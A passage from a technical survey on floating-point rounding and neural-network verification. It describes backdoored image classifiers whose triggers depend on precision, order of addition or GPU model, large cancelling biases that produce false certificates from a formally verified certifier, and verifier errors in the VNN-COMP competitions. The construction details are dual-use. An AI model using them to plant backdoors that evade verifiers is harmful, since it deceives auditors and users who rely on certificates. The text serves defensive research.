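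Interval arithmetic also bounds the executed network's output if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order as the machine, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. If the machine's two operands lie within the verifier's intervals, their rounded sum is at least the rounded-down sum of the lower bounds and at most the rounded-up sum of the upper bounds. The verifier's new interval therefore contains the machine's result, and the same argument applies to the next addition. In the example, a verifier that also starts with ω gets [ω, ω + 2] and then [ω, ω + 4], which contains both the machine's result and the exact one.

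The propositions concern sums of constants, but every neuron computes a sum, so networks have the same problem. More advanced verifiers have it too. DeepPoly and the CROWN family carry formulas through the network instead of plain intervals, but for a sum of constants these formulas reduce to interval arithmetic. DeepZ also widens its bounds at each addition to allow for other precisions and rounding modes. This widening is enough for the three-number example, but not for ω and nine 1s. A machine that starts with ω rounds away each 1 and returns ω, while a verifier that adds the 1s first still has a lower bound above ω after the widening.

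### Searching for the worst order

When the order of addition is unknown or changes between runs, a verifier could look for the order that gives the lowest result. A lower bound calculated for that order holds for all the others. The verifier could get an upper bound the same way, using the order that gives the highest result.

Adding the largest number first doesn't always give the lowest result, though it did in the first example, where both 1s were lost. Suppose the numbers are ω, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25, and the machine rounds to nearest. If it starts with ω, each 1.25 adds 2 after rounding, and the result is ω + 6. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 3.75, and ω + 3.75 rounds to ω + 4. Here, adding the largest number last gives the lowest result. Szász and colleagues prove that, in every rounding mode, sorting the numbers from largest to smallest can fail to give the lowest result,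 whether they are sorted by value or by absolute value.

They hypothesise, but have not proved, that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general. If so, an efficient method for finding it would also solve a large class of problems that researchers believe to be hard. In support, they cite a 2000 theorem by Kao and Wang about the similar problem of finding the order with the smallest worst-case error when some numbers are positive and others negative.

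### Sums that reveal how a machine adds

Szász and colleagues turned these examples into backdoors. Each contains a detector, a neuron whose inputs are always 1 whatever the input image, so it outputs the sum of its weights and bias. In real arithmetic that sum is constant, but on a computer it depends on the precision and the order of addition. The default order is left to right, which is common on a single-threaded CPU.

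| Detector | Sum | Exact value | Value from left to right | Value that triggers the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | ω + 1 − ω, with ω = 2^24 | 1 | 0 in binary32, 1 in binary64 | 0 in one network, 1 in another |
| Order1 | four terms of ω/4, then 1, then four terms of −ω/4, all repeated 15 times | 15 | 0 | anything except 0 |
| Order2 | 512 terms of 1/256, then ω, then −ω | 2 | 2 | 0 |
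| Order3 | 512 terms of 1, then ω, then −ω | 512 | 512 | 0 |

The order detectors are increasingly hard for a verifier to handle. In Order1, the default order of addition loses all fifteen 1s to rounding, while many other orders preserve some of them. A verifier that uses directed rounding in the default order gets an interval from 0 to 30, because each lost 1 widens the interval by 2. This interval includes the values that trigger the backdoor, so even simple interval arithmetic is enough to avoid a false certificate.

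In the default order, Order2 has no rounding error because the small terms add up to 2 and ω + 2 is representable. If ω comes in the first half of the list, the small terms before it add up to at most 1 and disappear when the machine adds ω. The small terms after ω disappear as each is added, and the final result is 0. A verifier that follows the default order calculates exactly 2 and misses the possible result of 0. But if it adds even one of the small terms after ω, the sum before ω is less than 2, so the lower bound rounds down to ω and the final interval includes 0. A verifier can therefore detect this backdoor by accident if it uses a different order.

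Order3 makes such an accident unlikely. If two 1s come before ω, they add up to 2, which is large enough not to be lost to rounding when ω is added. The result is 0, and a verifier's interval includes 0, only if ω comes first or second. If the 513 weights were shuffled at random and added one by one, with the bias −ω last, the chance of ω coming first or second would be about 0.4%.

The detectors are added to the same digit classifier that Zombori and colleagues used for their backdoor in 2021. When a detector triggers, every prediction moves up by one class, as it did with the backdoor. No pixel controls the shift this time, so a triggered network misclassifies nearly every image.

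### One computer with eight environments

The precision backdoors worked as intended. The network designed to misbehave in binary32 had an accuracy of 0.11% in that format and 98.11% in binary64, and the network designed to misbehave in binary64 showed the reverse pattern. A triggered network's accuracy is slightly above zero because the backdoor moves a few images that the original classifier gets wrong to the right class.

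For the order backdoors, Szász and colleagues compared the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and Flux (for the Julia language) on a CPU and a GPU. They fed the networks images one at a time or in batches of ten.

| Environment | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU, batch of 1 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| PyTorch, CPU, batch of 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU, batch of 1 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
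| PyTorch, GPU, batch of 10 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU, batch of 1 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU, batch of 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, GPU, batch of 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, GPU, batch of 10 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |

All of this happened on desktop hardware with the same models of processor and graphics card. Changing the batch size alone switched Order1 on or off in three of the four combinations of library and device. An auditor who tested that network with PyTorch on a GPU, ten images at a time, would measure 98.11% accuracy, but a customer who ran it the same way one image at a time would get 0.11%.

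Order2 triggered in only one environment, and Order3 never triggered.

### What the verifiers reported

Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images at radius 0.1, without specifying how the network would be deployed. The complete verifiers certified 97 of these images on the original classifier. The correct number for a network whose backdoor has triggered is 0.

The table gives the percentage of images that each verifier certified. RefineZono, the only one not yet introduced, adds a MILP solver to DeepZ.

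| Verifier | Precision | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | 97% | 0% | 97% | 97% |
| MN-BaB | 97% | 0% | 97% | 97% |
| Beta-CROWN | 97% | 0% | 97% | 97% |
| GCP-CROWN | 97% | 0% | 97% | 97% |
| RefineZono | 97% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| RefinePoly | 97% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| DeepPoly | 96% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| DeepZ | 94% | 0% | 0% | 94% |

Every verifier missed the precision backdoor and Order3. The 96% for DeepPoly and 94% for DeepZ match what these two incomplete verifiers reported for the original network, so, as in 2021, no one could tell from these results that anything is wrong.

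The precision result matters most in practice because the backdoor triggers in binary32, which is PyTorch's default and what most users would run. All these verifiers ran in binary64. Their certificates are true of the network in real arithmetic and in binary64, but false of it in binary32.

Szász and colleagues also ran Beta-CROWN in binary32 on the network that misbehaves in binary64, and it missed that backdoor too. This failure is different because the certificates are also false for the network in real arithmetic, where the detector's value is exactly 1 and triggers this version of the backdoor. Directed rounding in binary32 would have given an interval from 0 to 2 and exposed the trigger. According to Szász and colleagues, Beta-CROWN's implementation ignores rounding errors, so in this run it was not even theoretically sound.

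Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look. MIPVerify and MN-BaB reported 0% for Order1 because the backdoor had already triggered in the software they ran on, so the network misclassified the images before verification began. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on Order2 to luck, through either wider intervals or a different order of addition.

It is debatable whether the verifiers were wrong about Order3. Their certificates are true of the real-arithmetic network, and the backdoor did not trigger in any of the eight environments. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should find the backdoor anyway, because it is very hard to list the orders that a complex system might use. They add that the manual for ERAN, the toolbox containing the last four verifiers in the table, explicitly claims soundness for environments where the order varies. The Order3 result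 refutes that claim but does not show a danger on any known machine.

### Why an exact proof would not help

A verifier that calculated without rounding would have found the 2021 backdoor, but it would miss Order2, Order3 and the binary32 version of the precision backdoor. For these detectors it would calculate 2, 512 and 1 and conclude that the backdoor never triggers, which would be correct for the function that the weights define.

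More precision can make verification less reliable. For the precision detector, directed rounding in binary32 gives the interval from 0 to 2, which includes the trigger. The same calculation in binary64 gives exactly 1, which excludes the trigger.

Szász and colleagues concede that their weights are easy to spot, and say their aim was theoretical. As with the 2021 backdoor, an attacker could spread the weights over several layers, and adding noise to the weights should still work as a defence.

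### How much ordinary deployments vary

These backdoors depend on deployed systems adding numbers in different orders, and measurements show that they do. In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran the same image classifiers with the same version of TensorFlow on 75 hardware configurations, mostly in commercial clouds. The same network and input produced up to 26 different outputs.

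Across the 64 CPU configurations, each network produced between 3 and 16 different outputs, but repeated runs on any one configuration always gave the same output. The differences came mainly from how many numbers a processor handles per instruction and how many cores share the work, because both determine how the processor groups the terms of a sum.

GPUs were less predictable. In 39 of 99 cases, the same GPU gave different outputs for the same network and input. Before processing the first image, the software times several convolution algorithms on random data and picks the fastest for each layer. It times each only once, so a brief delay elsewhere in the computer can change which one it picks. In 33 runs on one Nvidia P100, the software picked six different sequences of algorithms, which led to four different outputs.

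These differences rarely changed the predicted class of a natural image. Schlögl and colleagues give an example from earlier work in which two Intel processors label an image a shirt with a confidence of 0.50000011, while an AMD processor labels it a coat with 0.49999996. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) showed in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* that an attacker can search for such inputs and amplify the differences between the mathematical libraries of Intel, Nvidia and Apple. The outputs of large language models also differ, and according to *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), the differences are systematic enough to help identify the software and hardware that produced an answer.

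The order of additions can also change between runs of the same algorithm. On a GPU, many threads may add to one running total in whatever order they finish. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) studied a simple classifier that adds 1,000 products in binary64, using inputs whose exact score was 0. Over 1,000 identical runs, the computed score varied by up to 0.9 × 10^−9 in either direction. When they simulated different orders instead, it varied by up to 3 × 10^−9. Repeated testing therefore covers only part of the possible range, and they found that a misclassification may appear as rarely as once in a thousand runs.

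Graph neural networks, which process data such as citation networks, can also give inconsistent predictions because a popular library for them adds numbers in an unspecified order by default. In tests, running a well-chosen matrix multiplication on the same GPU at the same time changed the order enough to flip some predictions in at least 75% of runs. With unchanged inputs, this lowered the average number of correct answers only from 405 to 403 out of 500. For inputs that an attack had already moved close to a decision boundary, accuracy fell by up to 4.6%. On a shared cloud GPU, another customer's work could have the same effect by accident. Dividing a GPU among several users also changed the order of addition, but limiting its power supply did not.

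### Hardware backdoors with ordinary weights

An attacker can also exploit the variation without enormous weights. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered three standard image classifiers so that a chosen image receives one class on one Nvidia GPU model and another class on a different GPU model. In binary32, the attack succeeded in at least 94% of attempts for every pair of devices, except for one network on two versions of the A100 whose calculations were identical. The altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

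These GPUs differ even on simple sums. If every entry of a 100 × 100 matrix is 0.01, the squares of the entries add up to exactly 1. An A100 that computes this sum using matrix operations gives about 0.99999994, while an H100 gives about 0.99999905.

This attack is much narrower than the one by Szász and colleagues. It changes the class of a chosen image, and its success rate falls below 50% when the attacker targets five images at once. It is also unlikely to produce false certificates, because it moves the decision boundary right next to the chosen image. The image is then not robust at any useful radius, so a verifier should not certify it. The attack does show that rejecting networks with very large weights would not stop every machine-triggered backdoor.

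Möller and colleagues tested several defences. Changing the batch size disabled only some of the backdoors. Running the network partly in lower precision reduced the success rate to 10–25%. Training the network further on clean data worked best, and after a single training step at most 6% of the backdoors still worked. Further training, like adding noise to the weights, disturbs a balance that the attacker has to set precisely.

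### Certificates for an unspecified machine

Szász and colleagues do not propose a practically sound verifier. They expect any such verifier to need strong assumptions about the deployed system, because the problem would otherwise take too much computation. This expectation is hard to reconcile with their demand that verifiers find Order3 even when the machine's order is unspecified.

One option is to fix the precision and the order of addition and have the verifier follow them exactly. Interval arithmetic is then practically sound, but the certificate covers only that configuration, and even a different batch size may invalidate it. GPUs also make the order hard to fix. TensorFlow has a setting that selects the first available convolution algorithm instead of the fastest, but Schlögl and colleagues point out that different GPUs support different algorithms. In *TAO*, a system for checking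 results from rented hardware, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) object that forcing identical results means giving up the chipmakers' optimised libraries and redesigning parallel sums by hand. A fixed order slows computation, but it does not limit what a network can compute. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* that, for any given order, networks with common activation functions can represent every function from floating-point inputs to floating-point outputs.

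The other option is to allow for every order at once. Murray's bound on the rounding error of a sum holds for any order, so the verifier does not need to find the worst one. In Order3, the absolute values of the 514 terms add up to about 2ω, so the bound on the error is about 1,028. The exact sum is 512, so the computed sum could be anywhere from about −516 to 1,540. That range includes 0, so a verifier that used it would not certify the network. This calculation takes almost no time, even if finding the worst order is NP-hard.

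However, such bounds can be very loose. Yao and colleagues compared worst-case bounds for individual operations in large networks with the differences they measured between four GPU models. For transformers, the type of network behind language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the bounds. The researchers also let a simulated attacker alter every intermediate result in the language model BERT-large by as much as the worst-case bounds allow. The attacker could force a chosen wrong class in 15% to 59% of attempts, depending on how far behind that class had been. When the limit was three times the measured differences, the attacker never succeeded. A verifier that allowed for the worst case at every step would have to leave many such inputs undecided, even if no real GPU would misclassify them. Limits based on measurements are tighter, but they are not guaranteed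 to hold on untested GPUs.

A rounding error bound that covers every order of addition does not cover every machine. It assumes that the machine uses a known number format and standard rounding, and that it actually computes the products in the sum. The Winograd algorithm and convolutions based on Fourier transforms compute different intermediate quantities, and GPU software may select either at run time. A certificate for an executed network therefore has to specify at least the number format and the type of algorithm, even if it leaves the order of addition open.

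## False certificates from a formally verified certifier

Many of the false certificates described so far could be blamed on the verifier's own software, because MIPVerify depends on solvers that round in ways outsiders cannot inspect, and some other tools contained ordinary bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) avoided both problems in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. Their certifier uses no solver and calculates with exact fractions, and they proved its code correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier. Murray later found inputs for which it still issues false certificates.

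This certifier is an incomplete verifier, and it returns no counterexample when it fails to certify an input. It over-estimates how quickly a network's scores can change. This over-estimation might have been enough to absorb rounding errors, as CROWN's was on Jia and Rinard's dimmed images.

### A margin, a slope and a radius

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, introduced the method. The certifier accepts an input x at radius r if

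m(x) > L · r.

Here m(x) is the margin by which the predicted class leads another class at x. L is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much that margin can change per unit of Euclidean distance. The certifier repeats the check for every other class. If the margin is 2 and L is 5, the margin can fall by at most 1.5 within a distance of 0.3 of x, so the predicted class stays ahead.

To find L, the certifier calculates the norm of each layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU never moves two values further apart, so the product of these norms limits how much the whole network can stretch a difference between two inputs. For the last layer, the certifier uses the difference between the two classes' weights. It calculates L only once per network, and then each input takes about 8 milliseconds.

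L is usually too high. A pair of inputs reaches the limit only if every layer stretches the difference between them as far as it can, and a single value of L has to cover the steepest part of the input space. Leino and colleagues therefore train their networks to keep L small. Even with this training, the certifier certified only 46.1% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.141. Murray's attacks found violating inputs for another 33.4%, leaving about a fifth of the images undecided.

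### What the proof covers

Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make Leino and colleagues' published software issue false certificates. One exploited a bug in the calculation of L. The program divides a vector by its length and, to avoid dividing by zero, first adds 10^−9 to the length, which makes L too small when the weights are small. They took an MNIST network not trained for robustness and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next. These changes cancel, so the network classifies images as before. The program then reported that the network was correct and robust at radius 1.58 on 98.42% of test images. They found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

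Another bug made the program certify, at any radius, any output whose scores were all equal. In the remaining failure, rounding made the program calculate L as 0 when the weights were near 10^−38, about the smallest that binary32 can store at full precision. The program therefore certified every output at every radius.

The verified certifier calculates each norm with Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above, whereas the earlier program approached it from below. It rounds square roots up, and when it shortens long fractions, it adds an upper limit on the resulting error. The proof assumes a few textbook facts about vectors and matrices, and it depends on Dafny working correctly. The verified program certified almost as many MNIST images at radius 0.3 as the unverified one (95.74% against 95.76%), but preparing the constants took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours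 for the CIFAR-10 network.

The theorem covers the network in real arithmetic, and Tobler and colleagues name floating-point execution as a gap that future work should close. Rounding can undermine a certificate at two inputs. At x, the theorem assumes that the scores given to the certifier are exact, but in practice they come from the executed network, and rounding may have enlarged the margin. At a nearby input x′, rounding can change the class that the executed network assigns.

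### Why the counterexamples have tiny radii

Suppose that, in exact arithmetic, the margin falls by s per unit of distance on the way from x to x′, where s is at most L. If x′ is at distance r, the margin there is

m(x) − s·r = (m(x) − L·r) + (L − s)·r.

The executed network can misclassify x′ only if the rounding errors exceed this sum. An attacker can bring the first bracket close to zero by choosing an x that barely passes the check. The other term comes from the over-estimation and grows with the radius. If L exceeds s by 1 and the rounding errors add up to 10^−6, false certificates can exist only at radii up to about 10^−6. Jia and Rinard attacked a complete verifier, which has no such term, so they could succeed at a radius of 0.1 per pixel.

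Murray's search starts from a test image and uses an attack program to find a nearby image in another class. It narrows down where the executed network changes class on the line between the two images, then moves back to find the furthest input that the certifier still certifies at a radius reaching across that point. The search found false certificates at radii of about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6 for the three naturally trained networks that Tobler and colleagues had used, running in binary32. Murray rechecked 30 certificates per network, including the distances, in exact fractions, so none of these depends on a distance that rounding shortened. The search also found false certificates at larger radii when the networks ran in 16-bit formats, which have much greater rounding errors.

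Murray searched for false certificates at the standard radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, and found none for these networks. The search started from every certified test image and ran a gradient attack of 200 steps with five restarts, rounding each candidate to a storable image with 256 levels per pixel. This result is unsurprising given the formula. At radius 0.3, if L exceeds s by 1, rounding would have to shift a margin by more than 0.3 to produce a false certificate.

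### Biases that cancel and leave an error behind

An attacker can use biases to enlarge the rounding errors without changing L. L depends only on the differences between a neuron's values for two inputs, and a bias cancels out of those differences because it shifts both values equally.

Suppose a network has one input x and one hidden neuron, h = max(x + 1,000,000, 0). The first class's score is h − 1,000,000, and the second class's score is always 0.52. In exact arithmetic the two large biases cancel, so the first score is x, the margin is x − 0.52, and L is 1. But binary32 numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so when the network runs, it in effect rounds x to the nearest sixteenth.

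| Input x | Exact margin | First score in binary32 | Margin in binary32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.625 | 0.105 |
| 0.531 | 0.011 | 0.5 | −0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.625 | 0.105 |
| 0.51 | −0.01 | 0.5 | −0.02 |

At input 0.63, the executed network computes a margin of 0.105. This is more than L times 0.1, so the certifier certifies the input at radius 0.1. But the executed network puts the input 0.531, which lies within that radius, in the second class. The certificate is therefore false for the executed network, although it is true for the real-arithmetic network, whose margin is positive everywhere above 0.52.

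At 0.6, the network again outputs a margin of 0.105 and the certifier again certifies radius 0.1, although the exact margin is 0.08. The input 0.51 is within 0.1 of 0.6, and both networks put it in the second class, so the certificate is false for both. The certifier's arithmetic was exact each time, but the margin it received for 0.6 was 0.025 too high.

Murray added a large bias to every neuron in the last hidden layer of each of the three image classifiers and set the output biases to cancel it. He then repeated the search from unmodified test images at the standard radii.

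| Network | Radius | Images certified, original network | Refuted, original network | Added bias | Refuted, altered network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 9,574 | 0 | 1 million | 24 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 8,365 | 0 | 3 million | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 4,612 | 0 | 4 million | 370 |

The certifier issued 9,549 certificates for the altered MNIST network, so Murray refuted about one in 400 of them. The true number of false certificates may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples. The higher counts for the other two networks may be partly due to their larger biases, because binary32 numbers near 3 or 4 million are 1/4 apart.

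The alteration hardly changed accuracy, so an ordinary test would not reveal it. The altered networks differ slightly from the originals even in exact arithmetic, because a bias of a million keeps every ReLU in that layer on. This difference does not affect the certificates, since L is valid whether or not those ReLUs switch.

The Dafny proof covers only networks without biases. Tobler and colleagues call the extension to biases straightforward, but it would not have prevented these false certificates, because L would stay the same. This limitation does not apply to the counterexamples at tiny radii, because those networks have no biases.

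All the refuted certificates are false for the network as Murray ran it, in IEEE 754 arithmetic. As in the small example, some may also be false for the real-arithmetic network. Murray repaired the certifier by subtracting bounds on the rounding error at both x and x′ from the margin, and the repaired version rejects all these counterexamples.

### Rounding in the calculation of the radius

The attack by Jin and colleagues exploits rounding in the certifier's own calculation. Its clearest form concerns linear classifiers, which choose a class by the sign of w·x + b. The exact distance from x to the decision boundary is

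R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. No other method can certify a larger radius, so there is no over-estimation to hide an error. If rounding makes the calculated R slightly too large, inputs just beyond the boundary fall inside the certified radius. The attack moves x in the direction of w by the calculated radius, then tries thousands of neighbouring floating-point inputs. For one handwritten 1, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925. The attack found an image at a calculated distance of 333.6087764918924 that the classifier labelled 0.

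On classifiers with random weights and up to 100 inputs, the attack succeeded in about half of cases in both binary32 and binary64. Jin and colleagues explain this rate by showing that the calculated radius is too large about half of the time. With a stricter measure that rounds the distance up, the success rate fell to about 5%, so most of the successes also depended on favourable rounding of the distance.

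They then calculated the radius with directed rounding and certified only the lower end of the resulting interval. The attack's success rate dropped to zero under both measures of distance. The classifier itself still ran in ordinary floating point, so this is good evidence that the attack needed the inflated radius.

Computing with exact fractions, as Tobler and colleagues' certifier does, would prevent the inflated radius just as well, but it would not prevent Murray's counterexamples. A certificate about a deployed network therefore needs a separate fix for each kind of error.

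The error in a certified radius can be large. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives an example for randomized smoothing, which certifies a classifier by taking a vote over noisy copies of the input. Limited precision led to a certified radius of 1.26 around a point with an adversarial example 0.8 away.

### The risk to ordinary networks

Murray's results suggest that this kind of certifier poses little practical risk for an unaltered network running in binary32. Two different images with 256 levels per pixel are at least 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. That is roughly 2,000 times the largest radius at which he found a false certificate, so none of those regions contains a second image that can be stored in this format. The evidence at standard radii is weaker, because it comes from a search that found no false certificates on three fairly small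 networks.

The risk is greater when a network's supplier has a reason to deceive. A bias of one million is as conspicuous as the weights in Zombori and colleagues' backdoor, but a buyer would notice it only by inspecting the biases, because it doesn't show in the accuracy or the certified rate. It does less damage than the backdoor, which made all of MIPVerify's certificates false. In 2022, Jin and colleagues knew of no deployed robustness certifier, though they expected that to change.

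Lower precision could make the problem matter without an attacker. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) extended Lipschitz certification to networks with one to two billion parameters, trained in bfloat16. That format has only 8 binary digits of precision, so its relative rounding errors can be 65,536 times those of binary32. The networks also use distance-preserving matrices, which keep L close to the network's real sensitivity. This allows more images to be certified, but it also shrinks the term (L − s)·r that protected Murray's unaltered networks. If users also ran such networks in bfloat16, rounding errors could plausibly exceed the remaining protection at radii large enough to matter.

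## Wrong answers on benchmarks, with no attacker

In the false certificates described so far, someone had chosen the weights, the image or the radius so that rounding would make the verifier give a wrong answer. The early literature contains little about how often this happens when nobody is trying to cause it. Jia and Rinard mention that Reluplex, one of the first complete verifiers, and MIPVerify had occasionally given incorrect results on large benchmarks, but they don't say how often or why. Reluplex is an SMT solver, a program that combines logical reasoning with arithmetic. SMT solvers can in principle calculate exactly, but Jia and Rinard note that those used for neural networks all use floating point for speed.

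More recent evidence comes from test problems with known answers and from the records of the annual competition, VNN-COMP.

### Nine problems with known answers

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes SAT-ReLU, a benchmark that Edoardo Manino designed to test verifiers for bugs. He generated 100 random logical formulas with 2 to 100 true-or-false variables. Half are satisfiable, meaning that some choice of values makes the formula true. He turned each formula into a ReLU network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, one hidden layer and two outputs. The first output checks the formula, and the second is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample is an input for which the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0, so one exists only if the formula is satisfiable.

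These counterexamples are isolated points. The second output is positive everywhere around such a point, so it must be exactly 0 at the point itself, and the condition holds with no margin. A verifier that rounds its lower bound on that output up even slightly will rule out the counterexample. The 20-variable problem by Neumaier and Shcherbina is fragile for the same reason.

Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, ran four verifiers on nine of the 100 problems, with a five-minute limit for each. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, adds case splitting to the bound propagation of the CROWN family. NeuralSAT combines techniques from logic solvers with linear programs that it passes to Gurobi. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, encloses the possible values of each layer in geometric shapes.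 Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. Tsao and Talbot turned off the attack programs that many verifiers run first, because an attack may find a counterexample before verification begins.

| Verifier | Counterexamples found | Correct certificates | False certificates | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, CPU and GPU (same results) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
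| PyRAT, CPU | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, CPU | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

All five false certificates concern the same two small problems. They are false for the real-arithmetic network because the underlying formulas are satisfiable. They are presumably false for the executed network too, because NeuralSAT and Marabou both found counterexamples. Tsao and Talbot's own solver, which rounds in the safe direction, made no mistakes, but it answered only those two problems. It returned a counterexample for each, so it issued no certificate that could have been false.

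α,β-CROWN had answered all 100 SAT-ReLU problems correctly in the 2025 competition. Tsao and Talbot note that its competition settings combined a MILP solver with attacks, whereas they used its default case splitting. A tool may therefore have avoided wrong answers partly because an attack found the counterexamples first.

### How strong the case for rounding is

Tsao and Talbot attribute the false certificates to rounding, but they ran no test that isolates its effect. Their argument is strongest for PyRAT, because its CPU version uses directed rounding while its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which gives no control over the rounding mode. However, switching rounding modes made the CPU version so slow that it timed out on both problems the GPU version got wrong, so the experiment does not show that directed rounding would have given the right answer.

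On one of the two problems, α,β-CROWN issued a false certificate on the CPU and left the question undecided on the GPU. Different rounding on the two devices could explain this, but so could a programming error in settings the competition does not use. α,β-CROWN can run in either binary32 or binary64, so repeating the test in both formats would have helped show which explanation is right. Nine problems are too few to estimate an error rate, especially on a benchmark where every counterexample is a single point.

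Tsao and Talbot also present an error by Gurobi, but it is weaker evidence. They gave Gurobi a set of trigonometric equations unrelated to neural networks and compared its solution with narrow intervals guaranteed to contain a true solution. Three of Gurobi's six values lay outside the intervals, by at most about 3 × 10^−14, which is far less than its default tolerance of 10^−6. Gurobi was therefore within its documented accuracy, and the result has little bearing on false infeasibility.

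### How the competition detects a wrong answer

VNN-COMP covers many more problems. A tool earns 10 points for a correct certificate or counterexample, gets nothing if it gives no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. This discourages guesses but doesn't require proof, because a tool gains on average from any answer that is more than 93.75% likely to be right. One regular entrant, SobolBox, samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes, and certifies the property if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such certificates as "high-confidence but unsound".

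The organisers usually do not know the right answer. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. If the network violates the property on that input, they penalise every tool that certified the property. If nobody supplies a valid counterexample, all certificates for that property count as correct.

In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) told participants on behalf of the organisers that some inputs passed this check as valid counterexamples on one machine but not on another. This is the clearest sign of rounding in the competition's records. The network and the input were the same on both machines, so a bug in a verifier could not explain the difference. Kaulen and colleagues attribute it to rounding and write that they had not seen the problem in earlier years.

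They responded by publishing two sets of results, one requiring a counterexample to violate the property exactly on the organisers' machine and the other allowing it to fall short by up to 10^−6. The 2026 organisers replaced both with the rule described earlier, under which a near miss never counts against another tool's certificate.

### The recorded errors

The table combines the 2025 counts with Ladner and colleagues' counts for 2026. The counts cover the regular track, meaning the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. A dash means the tool did not take part.

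| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance 10^−6 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 62 | 495 | 1,135 |

Most of these errors probably have nothing to do with rounding. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples made them invalid, so many of its errors were false counterexamples rather than false certificates. SobolBox, which never attempted a proof, accounts for most of the 2025 errors. NNV's 19 errors all came from one benchmark of small colour photographs. These may be due to a statistical method that NNV's developers use for some larger networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. The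 counts also include violations that a tool reported without supplying a counterexample. The organisers give no cause for NeuralSAT's 94 errors or nnenum's 58.

Excluding Agate and SobolBox, about 0.06% of answers in 2025 were wrong if counterexamples had to be exact, or 0.5% with the tolerance, and 0.75% were wrong in 2026. Several tools had no recorded errors in 2026, including Vibecheck, which finished second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding agent.

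### Contradictory answers that both earned points

The results for individual benchmarks show why a tolerance of one millionth increased the 2025 total eightfold. The safeNLP benchmark tests whether small classifiers of chatbot questions give the same answer when someone rephrases the question. α,β-CROWN answered all 1,080 problems, with 433 certificates and 647 counterexamples, and received full credit. Without the tolerance, SobolBox received credit for 795 certificates on the same problems, at least 362 of which contradict a counterexample that also earned points. With the tolerance, the organisers counted 403 of SobolBox's certificates as wrong instead of 21, and its safeNLP score fell from 6,950 to −54,170.

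NNV scored higher than any other tool on its photograph benchmark without the tolerance, but scored zero with it. Wu reports that applying the tolerance changed the overall competition ranking only by swapping fifth and sixth place.

The tolerance can also make a true certificate look false. PyRAT, running without a GPU, certified 97 properties on a benchmark of indoor scenes. All 97 counted as correct until the organisers applied the tolerance, which turned two into errors. PyRAT was right if the disputed inputs only come within 10^−6 of violating the properties, but the scores don't show whether they do.

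### Hidden counterexamples

If no tool can find a counterexample to a difficult property, the organisers cannot tell whether the certificates for it are true. To address this, Xingjian Zhou and colleagues proposed a benchmark in 2024 with hard-to-find counterexamples planted by its designers. Tsao and Talbot, whose own small test found no errors in Marabou, note that this work had already raised doubts about its soundness.

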